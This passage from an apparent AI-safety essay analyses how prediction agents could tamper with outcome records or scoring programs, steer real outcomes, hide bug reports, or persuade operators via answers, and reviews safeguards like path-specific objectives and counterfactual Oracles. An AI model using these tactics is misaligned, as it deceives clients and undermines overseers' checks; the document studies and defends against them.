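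The predictor can score well whatever the record contains, as long as it matches the prediction, so the forgery could be reassuring or alarming. A water authority might ration water because the database falsely recorded a drought. The reinforcement learner's fake reward misleads anyone who uses the reward to judge its work, but faking it doesn't require falsifying any facts about the weather.

Everitt and Hutter compare the reinforcement learner with somebody deciding whether to enter Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imaginary device that provides the most pleasant delusions possible but leaves its user useless to the real world. They conclude that the reinforcement learner would enter. Ring and Orseau's predictor would enter too, but it wouldn't need the pleasant delusions, since a machine that always showed it the same grey rectangle would be just as good.

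Ring and Orseau's threshold also applies to a forecaster whose reward is one minus its Brier loss. When the chance of rain is 0.6, an honest forecaster expects a reward of 0.76, so it would switch to forging the record by the time it was 81% sure that it could. When the chance is 0.95, the expected reward is about 0.95 and the threshold is about 95%. The forecaster would therefore forge at a lower level of confidence in a less predictable climate, even if it is equally skilled in both climates.

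### A dark room instead of a false record

If a grey rectangle is enough for a predictor, it may not need a delusion box. It could go into a dark, silent room and predict more darkness. Brain researchers call this the *dark-room problem*, and they have argued about it because of the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Under this principle, living things act and perceive so as to minimise surprise, where a sensation is surprising if the organism's model of the world made it improbable. (Free energy is an upper limit on this surprise.) If that is right, it is puzzling that animals play and explore instead of staying in a dark corner.

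Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers it by distinguishing H(s), the entropy of the sensations by themselves, from H(s | m), the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with the model m. A dark room makes H(s) very low, but he thinks organisms minimise H(s | m). A person whose model predicts light and company will find the room surprising and leave. Some cave animals have models that predict darkness, so they stay.

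Thornton worries that this makes the principle true by definition, because wherever an animal settles, we can say that its model predicted that place. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fittest are defined as those that survive.

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone argue that the obvious solutions fail. Hunger won't drive a pure error-minimiser from the room, since hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction of what would happen to him there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Adding the prediction "I don't linger in dark rooms" gets the agent to leave, but they object that the same device could explain any behaviour, such as people dancing because they predicted that they wouldn't stand still.

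Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that organisms have optimistic predictions that they keep despite contrary evidence. For example, a body may keep expecting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room. These would satisfy all the bodily predictions, but they doubt that anyone would stay. They also note that people act against their own pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to step in, whereas an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more.

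In another reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising its errors over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the room and accept more errors for a while. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has specified how long this period is. They add that terminally ill people still take the trip they always wanted, and that better predictions can hardly be the reason.

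This dispute is mostly about whether one principle can explain human life. For an artificial predictor, the only question is whether it scores higher in the room, and the replies are less reassuring on that point. A program that learns from whatever it observes will soon have a model that predicts darkness, so H(s | m) will fall along with H(s). Designers could give it fixed expectations that lead it to leave the room, but it would then be steering, because it would be acting to make its predictions come true.

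Curiosity would work better, but the agent's objective has to reward it. In Seth and colleagues' mathematics, the agent minimises a quantity that includes a term rewarding expected changes in its beliefs, much like the reward given to the *AIXIjs* agent that ignored the noisy tile. They say that this term arises naturally when an agent plans over a sequence of future actions. A Brier loss has no such term. If a predictor can stay in the dark room for good and answer only questions about the room, its loss is already zero, and nothing it could learn outside would lower it.

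Seeking the dark can be tampering or steering, depending on the question. Suppose a home robot has a motion-detecting camera and gets a score for predicting movement. A cat often walks through the living room at unpredictable times.

| What the robot does | If the question is whether its camera will detect movement | If the question is whether anything will move in the living room |
|---|---|---|
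| Programs a delusion box to show "no movement" | Steering | Record tampering |
| Sits in a dark cupboard | Steering | Record tampering |
| Shuts the cat out of the living room | Steering | Steering |

The camera in the cupboard works perfectly, and its data isn't forged. But if the family wants to know about the living room, the camera's "no movement" reading no longer records what happens there. The robot that shuts out the cat keeps the record faithful, and its predictions are perfectly accurate about both the camera's readings and the living room.

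A family might also ask about movement in whichever room the robot is in. Going to the cupboard then changes which room the question is about, but not what happens in any room, so the robot resembles the forecaster who answers only the easy questions.

### Hibbard's reply and what it would do for a predictor

All four of Ring and Orseau's agents compute their utility from the observations they receive. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes computing it from the agent's model of the world instead. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is satisfied that they are reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film about happy dogs wouldn't add to his satisfaction, because he knows he would learn nothing from it about his own dogs.

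Hibbard's agent learns how its environment works during a training period, then switches to a utility function that refers to something in the learned model. The designers can't know in advance what the model will look like, so they supply a description, such as "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent looks for the part of its model that fits.

Both of his worked examples are predictors. In the simpler one, the environment contains a bit that the agent can observe directly. The bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets 1 for correctly guessing the bit's next value and 0 for a wrong guess. If it watches the bit, it can be certain of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to control what it sees, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5, so it doesn't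 use the box. An agent scored on predicting its observations, rather than the bit itself, would prefer the box because it would raise its average to 1.

The agent avoids the box because its knowledge of the bit goes out of date, which makes its best guess less accurate. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason does not apply in a fully deterministic environment. Once the agent has learned such an environment, it can predict everything without looking, so it loses nothing by blinding itself.

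He also considers whether the agent might rewrite its utility function into one that the box could satisfy. He proves that the agent won't, because it would judge the change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, an assumption that Ring and Orseau drop in the second half of their paper.

Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no general proof. The designers' description may also fail to match anything in the model. Everitt and Hutter consider this kind of specification the main drawback of the approach, particularly if the model is a neural network that its designers can't interpret. For the rain station, someone would have to find the part of the network that represents rain at the station and be sure that it doesn't represent the line in the database.

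If they succeeded, the forecaster would gain nothing by editing the database, because its score would depend on its own best estimate of whether it had rained. It would even have a reason to keep the gauge working. But the client would lose the independent check that the record used to provide, and a forecaster with a mistaken model would be scored against its own mistaken estimates. Hibbard accepts in a later note that the approach needs an accurate model, and says an agent without one will have simpler problems than wireheading, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair. A forecaster's errors might be much harder for the client to notice than that.

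The proposal also doesn't prevent steering. In Hibbard's examples, the agent can't affect the bit it has to guess, just as McCarthy's forecaster couldn't affect the weather. If we give the agent a switch that stops the bit from changing, it can raise its average from 0.875 to 1 by using the switch and continuing to watch. Similarly, a robot with a model-based utility function would stay out of the cupboard and keep its camera clean, but it would still shut out the cat.

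## Reward-tampering diagrams applied to prediction

Hibbard was mainly concerned with agents that are supposed to change the world, so it isn't surprising that his proposal lets the robot shut out the cat. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had the same kind of agent in mind when they drew causal influence diagrams of reward tampering. Redrawing their diagrams for a forecaster shows why an analysis that identifies both kinds of tampering can miss steering.

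### Rocks, diamonds and two kinds of tampering

In reinforcement learning, engineers write or train a program that turns information about an agent's surroundings into a number, and the agent tries to make that number large. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this program the *implemented reward function*. The *intended reward function* is the one that would encourage the agent to do the task the engineers want done. The two can differ, and the agent receives only the number from the implemented one.

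Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each time step the agent receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

where d and r can each be 1 or −1. The intended values are d = 1 and r = −1, but the program starts with them the wrong way round. A user in the grid corrects both values if the agent visits the user's tile. Two other tiles flip d and r whenever the agent stands on them.

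Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and ignore the time it takes to move them. An agent that visits the user and delivers only the diamond gets 1 per step. If it walks around the user and delivers only the rocks, it gets 2. If it also flips d, so that both values are 1, and delivers everything, it gets 3. An ideal reinforcement learner will choose this last arrangement, even though it is worth 1 − 2 = −1 under the intended reward function.

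The designers hoped the implemented reward function would come to match the intended one, as long as the agent didn't walk around the user or step on the two tiles. *Reward function tampering* means influencing the implemented function by breaking a condition like this. Walking around the user therefore counts as tampering, even though the agent never touches the program.

In a second version of the grid, the reward function counts diamonds correctly but gets its information from the agent's camera, which covers four tiles. When the agent stands on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in part of the picture and stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four parts with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area. This is *input tampering*, which means changing how task-relevant features affect the reward function's input, beyond the intended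 range of variation. A self-driving car that used a GPS bug to appear to have arrived would also be tampering with its input.

### The paths behind the two claims

Claim 1 in the paper is that an ordinary reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The path behind it is:

action → implemented reward function → reward

The agent steps on a tile, which changes d, which changes the reward for the same arrangement of rocks and diamonds. Claim 6 makes the equivalent point about input tampering, for which the path is:

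action → observation process → observation → reward

Here the agent's action changes how the grid produces a picture, and the altered picture raises the reward. In both claims, the agent "may" have the goal, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward for everything, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

Both diagrams also contain the path action → state → reward. The agent pushes a diamond, the diamond's position changes, and the reward goes up. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues want the agent to use this path, because the user benefits from where the diamonds are and rarely from what the reward function contains.

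### Translating the terms

The rain station has an equivalent for each part of these diagrams:

| Reward-tampering diagrams | Rain station |
|---|---|
| State | The weather, including whether it rains |
| Observation process | The gauge, observer and database |
| Observation | The outcome record |
| Implemented reward function | The scoring program |
| Intended reward function | The score that the client meant to use |
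| Reward function tampering | Scoring tampering |
| Input tampering | Record tampering |
| Action → state → reward | Outcome steering |

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) supports matching input tampering with record tampering, since it classes a falsified report as input tampering.

The translation also settles a case that the earlier definitions left unclear. Suppose the scoring program has a time-zone bug that helps the forecaster, and the forecaster deletes an email reporting it. The program stays the same, but somebody would otherwise have fixed the bug, so the forecaster has changed how the program will compute later scores. This is scoring tampering, for the same reason that walking around the user is reward function tampering.

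Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out a practical difference between the two kinds of tampering. Anyone with access to a reward function can try any input and see the output, but the process that produces the input is harder to test because it takes the state of the world as its input. A client can run a thousand invented forecasts and records through the scoring program in an afternoon, but can't produce a thousand wet and dry days to test the gauge.

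They also explain that an agent has some reason not to tamper with its camera if it needs the same images to navigate. The rain forecaster lacks this reason, since it can still observe the weather after forging the record.

In the rain station diagram, an arrow runs directly from the forecast to the scoring program. The rocks-and-diamonds formula has no equivalent, because pushing a diamond earns reward only by changing the state.

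### The path that a forecaster doesn't need

If we remove the arrow from action to state in the grid, the agent can't move anything, so it has no legitimate way to earn reward. A forecaster with no path to the rain can still look at the sky, report 0.6 and expect a loss of 0.24. Designers of reinforcement learners need the path through the state, but a client who wants forecasts usually doesn't need the forecaster to be able to influence the outcome, and usually doesn't want it to.

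A predictor can pass a check for reward tampering and still have an unwanted way to improve its score. Suppose a forecaster can't touch the database or the scoring program, which rules out both tampering paths, but can order cloud seeding to make its rain forecasts come true. It would then improve its score by changing the weather, which is part of the state, and the reward-tampering analysis counts that path as legitimate. This is an inference from the diagrams, not a claim by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, who study agents that are supposed to act on the world.

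*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019), co-written by three of the paper's four authors, had already diagrammed the unwanted path for a predictor. In its example, a question-answering system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, investors believe it, and the company goes bankrupt. The system gets full reward because its answer was accurate. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues trace this to the path answer → world state → reward and call the incentive problematic. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) likewise calls it undesirable for such a system to have both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

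*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) identifies the arrow from prediction to outcome as the difference between such cases and ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, come closest to stating the asymmetry. They study algorithms that change the data they will later receive. Their diagrams mark the incentive to do this as desirable in ordinary reinforcement learning but undesirable for a supervised learner whose predictions affect later data. Their example is a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by learning to predict better or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. For news recommendation, they regard the second method as a form of cheating.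 They add that whether the incentive is desirable depends on context, and they don't distinguish steering outcomes from tampering with records.

The asymmetry has exceptions, since some predictions are supposed to change what happens. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions predicting an illness in time to prevent it. Even then, the designers probably wouldn't want the prediction score to reward the system for influencing the outcome. If the system gives a 0.9 chance of a crash, its Brier loss is 0.81 when the driver brakes in time and 0.01 when the driver ignores the warning and crashes, so a system that optimized only its score would favor warnings that don't work.

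### What a list of states and rewards leaves out

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the possible states and actions, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that reward function tampering "cannot be determined" from such a description. In the grid's description, the tile that flips d is a square that makes diamonds worth more, like a power-up in a computer game. We can call stepping on it tampering only if we know that the designers regard d as part of the reward function and intended the agent to leave it alone.

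Everitt, Kumar and colleagues also note that a diagram of the same process can have one node for the whole state, or separate nodes for the reward function and the rest of the state. With one node, the tampering path becomes part of action → state → reward, and the diagram doesn't distinguish tampering from pushing a diamond.

We need still more information to identify steering as unwanted. Suppose a builder and an independent surveyor each name a completion date for a bridge, each pays £1,000 for every day their date is off, and either can order overtime. They have the same choices, consequences and penalties, so the same decision process describes them both. But if the work is running late, the builder ought to order overtime and the surveyor ought not to.

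Labelling the outcome, the record and the scoring process wouldn't distinguish the builder from the surveyor, because neither has tampered with anything. The designers would also have to specify who is allowed to influence the completion date. This is separate from specifying whether the question is about the bridge or the certificate recording its completion.

### The recommender that makes its users angry

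The computer scientist Stuart Russell has hypothesized that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". This is the closest thing to a current example of tampering in Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' paper, which counts it as tampering with the reward process if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content.

The platform treats a like as a record of whether a post was useful. Suppose a calm user likes 60% of useful posts and 10% of useless ones, while an angry user likes 90% of both. If the algorithm makes the user angry, it changes the chance of a like even when the post's usefulness stays the same, so making the user angry is record tampering by the test used for the rain gauge.

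Now suppose the system decides which posts a user sees first and is scored on its forecast of whether the user will like the next useful post. The best forecast is 0.6 for a calm user, with an expected Brier loss of 0.24, and 0.9 for an angry user, with an expected loss of 0.09. The outcome is the like itself, and the platform counts likes correctly. Anger is a cause of the outcome, so making the user angry is steering, and an auditor who checked only for tampering would find nothing wrong.

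In the recommender that Everitt, Carey and colleagues analysed, clicks are the objective itself, not a proxy for usefulness. By the same test, shifting users' opinions to get clicks therefore isn't tampering.

The evidence that real platforms behave this way is weaker than the argument that they might. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders trained to do well over a long period have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. But an incentive doesn't show that any particular system has learned to act on it.

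### Testing for the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues also define the unwanted path precisely. Suppose a forecaster follows one of its best strategies, but one variable X takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision still affects everything else as before. If this changes the expected score, and would do so for every best strategy, the forecaster has an *instrumental control incentive* on X.

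The cinema analyst, whose report p makes the chance of success 0.3 + 0.5p, has this incentive. The best report, 1.0, has an expected loss of 0.20. If the newspaper still scored a report of 1.0 but the appeal went as it would have after a report of 0.6, the expected loss would double to 0.40. If nobody read the forecast, the two losses would be equal.

### Scoring only the permitted paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training agents on only the effects that travel along permitted paths. The designers decide which parts of the state are *delicate*, meaning that rewards for them are hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm them. They also choose a default action. The agent's *path-specific objective* is the reward its action would bring if the delicate parts turned out as they would have under the default action.

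In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the rewards as if the person always stayed on the short path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, the agent detects this and takes the short path.

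Similarly, a forecaster should report that a major donor has withdrawn from the cinema appeal, but should have no reason to make donors withdraw.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals against reward tampering are special cases in which the reward function is the delicate part. Their framework can also cover steering if the designers treat the outcome as delicate too. They can do this even for an outcome that is easy to value, as rain is for a farmer, because Farquhar and colleagues accept other reasons for keeping something off the permitted paths. One is legal, since deliberately moving a share price may be market manipulation. Another is a division of roles, as when judges have to apply the law without regard to the political consequences. This second reason fits forecasters well, since the town council may want to decide for itself whether to help the cinema.

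In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the positions of the diamonds couldn't be treated as delicate, because the agent would then get no credit for moving them.

### Choosing a default forecast

The default matters when the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose the newspaper's default is to publish 0.5, which gives the cinema a 0.55 chance. An analyst with a path-specific objective will report 0.55, but publishing that report would raise the chance to 0.575. If the default is to publish 0, the analyst will report 0.3, and publishing that would raise the chance to 0.45.

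| Default forecast | Chance under the default | Analyst's report | Chance after publishing the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In every row, the analyst has no incentive to influence the appeal and honestly reports what would happen under the default. The third row is the only one where the report is also an accurate forecast of what happens after publication, and the newspaper would have to know the answer already to choose that default.

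A newspaper that covered many similar appeals could use each published forecast as the default for the next one. The reports would approach 0.6, as the analyst's repeated corrections did earlier. But each report would affect the outcome used to score the next report, so an analyst who cared about later scores would again have a reason to exaggerate.

It may also be hard to find out what would have happened under the default. For a single forecast, the newspaper could publish the default and keep the analyst's report sealed until the appeal was over. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions, such as a model of how appeals normally develop.

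### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective on a simulated content recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. Over 100 runs, the objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

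Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove. A shaky bank is probably unstable in this sense, because a newspaper's honest forecast of trouble could start a run even if the newspaper had nothing to gain.

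The design might also fail to determine how a trained system reasons. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the term *consequence-blind* for a predictor that never considers its predictions' influence when judging how likely they are to come true. It concludes that we don't know whether realistic training would favour such a predictor.

### Later uses of the same paths

*MONA* (2025) applies the same path criterion to agents that optimise for one step at a time and get an overseer's approval in place of later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, but a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step. A forecaster trained this way would have no reason to make next month's questions easier. It might still have an incentive to influence the event in the current question, because one step might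 include the report, the event and the score.

Boeken and colleagues change the question instead. They call a question *forecast-invariant* if, once we know how people reacted to the forecast, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. In symbols, P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where F is the forecast, A is the reaction and Y is the outcome.

In the Covid-19 example, suppose policy makers impose social distancing only when the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing alone determines whether there are many infections. A forecast above one half makes the chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no single forecast can be correct. But a forecaster can correctly give separate chances of 0 with distancing and 1 without it.

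This works best when the reaction is a clear decision by a few people. At the cinema, the reaction is the donations, so a forecaster who is told how much people will give only has to check whether the total reaches the target.

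## Safeguards and the route each one closes

A client can secure the database and the scoring program, or choose a design in which the forecaster gains nothing by tampering with them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, so they look for designs that remove the reason to tamper. Other researchers have tried to remove the reason to steer real outcomes, but most of their proposals assume that nobody tampers with the record.

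### Scoring next month's forecasts with this month's program

An ordinary reinforcement learner evaluates each predicted future by the reward it would actually receive in that future, which can give it an incentive to tamper with its reward function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem while designing "Gödel machines", hypothetical agents that can change any part of their own code. His solution was for the agent to evaluate every predicted future with its current reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*.

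Suppose the rain forecaster plans this way, and its present program computes the Brier loss. The forecaster considers rewriting the program to return zero and then reporting 0.1 every day without looking at the sky. The new program would output a loss of 0, but the forecaster evaluates the plan with its present program, which gives an expected loss of 0.49, so it rejects the plan.

The agent may still care which program runs next month, because that program will guide its later decisions. If it takes this into account, it has a reason to protect the present program, bugs included. It might delete the email about the time-zone bug so that it keeps pursuing the same score. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, this agent avoids the user who would correct its reward function and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present reward function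 would guide all its later decisions, even though it won't. That agent has no reason to protect or change the function. In the grid, it lets the user correct the function and gathers diamonds as intended.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption can fail if clients can read a forecaster's scoring program. The forecaster might then want a program that looks stricter, because clients would trust its forecasts and act on them.

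Even if the assumption holds, tampering with the records still lowers the forecaster's loss. This month's program will read next month's database, so if the forecaster has edited the database and reports 0.8, the program will return a loss of 0.16 instead of 0.24. Cloud seeding lowers the loss by the same amount.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns Schmidhuber's idea into a working training method. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It then uses the agent's already learned reward model to estimate how well each copy would do. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it is expected to do at least as well as the other.

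They tested this on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, all with planted exploits. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. Ordinary learners used the exploits, while the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial experience without exploits. In the one task where the researchers tried it without such experience, it did no better than the ordinary learner.

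In the task most like record tampering, an agent waters tomatoes near a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked on this task only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. A filter for a rain forecaster would need a similar model. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the filter always rejects any experience that would lower real performance by more than 2ε. But an estimate based on the edited database puts the forecaster's loss at 0.16 when it is really 0.28, an error of 0.12. The guarantee then covers only damage greater than 0.24, so it doesn't cover this edit, which does damage of 0.04.

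### A forecaster graded on its own beliefs

Hibbard proposed computing reward from an agent's model of the world, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call *belief-based reward*. They explain that this removes the agent's reason to tamper with its observations only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can collect reward by getting into a state that the function misreads. The observations also have to reveal, at least sometimes, whether the agent has done the task, because its beliefs can't contain more information than its observations provide.

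Scoring an agent against its own beliefs is reasonable when its task is to move diamonds, because the user wants diamonds in the goal area and the beliefs are only a way to measure whether they are there. A forecaster's client wants the beliefs themselves to be accurate, and scoring the forecaster against those same beliefs can't test that.

Suppose a forecaster mistakenly believes that it rains at the station on every cloudy day. On each cloudy day it reports a probability of 1, and afterwards it still believes that it rained, so its belief-based loss is 0. If rain falls on 60 of every 100 cloudy days, its real loss is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 it would get by reporting 0.6. A client who saw only the belief-based score would think the forecaster was perfect, but a client with a rain gauge would discover the error within a week or so.

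The designers could correct the mistake by training the forecaster's model on the gauge's readings. But then they would be relying on the outcome record again, and anyone who edited the database would corrupt the model's training data. Belief-based reward therefore removes the forecaster's reason to falsify the record only if the designers stop using the record as a check, and it does nothing to prevent steering.

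### Adding measurements

Independent measurement keeps the outside check and makes it harder to corrupt. Suppose the client installs five gauges and scores the forecaster on what the majority show. If an intruder has a separate 10% chance of getting into each gauge, the chance of controlling at least three is under 1%. That chance is still 10% if one password opens all five gauges and the intruder has a 10% chance of getting it.

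Repeating a measurement helps when the outcome lasts. An observer can return the next day to see who holds a town, so an overnight edit to a map doesn't have to determine the score. Repetition can't help with an outcome such as yesterday evening's air temperature, because it can no longer be measured.

The score could also depend on what the forecaster did. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that a reward function with access to the agent's whole history could give a reward only when the agent had followed one approved sequence of actions, which would rule out input tampering. They admit that this is impractical, because anyone who knew the right actions could program them directly. A client could use a weaker version and withhold the score whenever the access logs showed that the forecaster had opened the database. This would work only against tampering that the logs record.

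None of these measures prevents steering, because seeded rain falls into every gauge.

### An Oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their *counterfactual Oracle* to remove the incentive to influence people through its answers. After the Oracle answers a question, a random draw decides whether to erase the answer, which happens rarely. If the answer is erased, nobody ever reads it, and the automatic system scores it. Otherwise, the Oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

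The design multiplies the usual score S(F, o) by I, which is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The Oracle's best answer is therefore the expected value of F, the quantity in question, when nobody reads the answer. An answer that would frighten investors or flatter its operators scores no higher, because the Oracle is scored only when nobody has read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company i earned 26 − i. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast.

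Company 20 therefore earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast. If the Oracle forecasts 6 and people read it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would raise the profit to 8.88. The self-fulfilling forecast x satisfies x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. An Oracle scored on published forecasts could publish 10.5 and be exactly right, because the forecast itself would raise the company's profit by 75%, from 6 to 10.5.

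The counterfactual Oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because the companies kept earning 30% more than it had forecast. The design therefore removes the Oracle's incentive to steer outcomes but not its influence on them, so clients have to adjust for the effect of publication themselves. Sometimes clients want the unread forecast. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks are hoping for self-defeating predictions. For example, a health ministry would want to know how many people will be infected if nobody reacts.

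The design has practical drawbacks. If the draw erases one answer in a hundred, the Oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. The client must do without each erased answer and must not ask a second Oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first might predict what would happen after people read the second one's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment when the answer is erased, or there will be no outcome to score the answer against.

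Erasure also blocks only the influence of the answer. If the Oracle could place orders with company 20 as well as forecast its profit, it could make the profit more predictable even if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the Oracle can only answer questions.

Armstrong and O'Rorke propose a second design, which restricts the Oracle to a list of answers that are unlikely to help it escape, such as "yes" and "no". The Oracle can still steer outcomes, because a single "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail could start a run on the bank. They say the worst questions for this Oracle are those where an unlikely answer can become likely because the Oracle gives it.

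### Who marks the erased answers?

All of this depends on the designers' condition that nothing can manipulate the validation system. If something can, the design may make tampering harder to notice, because the Oracle is rewarded only in episodes where a machine scores the answer and no person sees it.

Suppose the marking program has a bug, and a certain string of characters makes it copy the Oracle's answer into the field for the final value f. The answer then matches the record perfectly, which makes that string the Oracle's best answer to every question. People would easily spot the string, because the Oracle can't predict the draw and so has to give the same string in the 99 cases out of 100 where they read the answer. It would not be easy to spot if the Oracle could hide it inside a sensible-looking forecast.

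One safeguard is to make the scoring system too simple to manipulate. The Oracle could answer only with a number, which one machine would store. A second machine would look up the company's profit, and a third would subtract one number from the other. This is much easier to secure than a system that reads free text. It protects the path from the answer to the record, but someone else could still falsify the company's accounts, and the Oracle would learn to predict the false figures.

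The Oracle's objective might also include reward for later questions. It could then use an answer that people will read to persuade them to install a more generous marking program, even though it gets no reward for that answer. Shutting the Oracle down after each question doesn't rule this out, because a nearly identical copy will answer the next one. The designers would have to limit the Oracle's objective to its reward for the current question. This may be possible, since they choose the objective, but it is a further assumption beyond the erasure.

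A more general objection is that these safeguards pit engineers against a system that may be cleverer than they are. That seems right about the marking system but less fair to the erasure mechanism, which gives the Oracle no reason to work against it as long as the marking is secure.

Holtman proposes a version in which no answers are actually erased. The system plans its answer using a model of a world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays the answer in the real world. Clients receive every answer, but the system has to predict what happens in a situation that never occurs in its data. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them no more about this one than a blank screen. Nobody could check these predictions directly, because there would be no record of what happens when the screen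 is blank.

### Labels fixed before the forecast

A simpler way to stop a forecast from changing the outcome is to release it only after the outcome is known. The rain forecaster could give its report to a notary in a sealed envelope. The next evening, the client would copy the day's record to a disk that the forecaster can't reach, open the envelope and compute the score. The forecast can't have influenced the rain or an observer who decided whether a drizzle counted.

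The client can't use a sealed forecast to plan a harvest. Sealing a random sample of forecasts and releasing the rest solves this problem, and is essentially what the counterfactual Oracle does.

Engineers can avoid the delay by training on questions that have already been resolved, like those in the station's old logs. This prevents more kinds of steering than sealing the forecast in an envelope, because a forecaster whose report is sealed can still order cloud seeding to make it come true. But old questions may differ from the ones clients ask today. Engineers can avoid this mismatch by using a random sample of current questions. If the model can't predict which questions will be sampled, it can't behave well on only those.

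Freezing the labels early protects them from the forecaster only if the forecaster can't edit the stored copy. It also doesn't correct errors already in the labels. A training set built from settled bets on the temperature in Paris would include the reading of 21.9°C from the evening of 15 April, and a model trained on it would learn to expect occasional warm evenings that no other station recorded. The score can also be too high for a reason unrelated to tampering or steering. If the model was trained on newspapers from 2025, it may answer a question about an election in 2024 by recalling the result rather than forecasting it.

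The marking program needs separate protection, because a fixed label doesn't help if someone can rewrite the code that compares it with the forecast. The method covers only training, so a newspaper that later keeps whichever model scores best in use will again reward any steering.

### Conditional questions and competing forecasters

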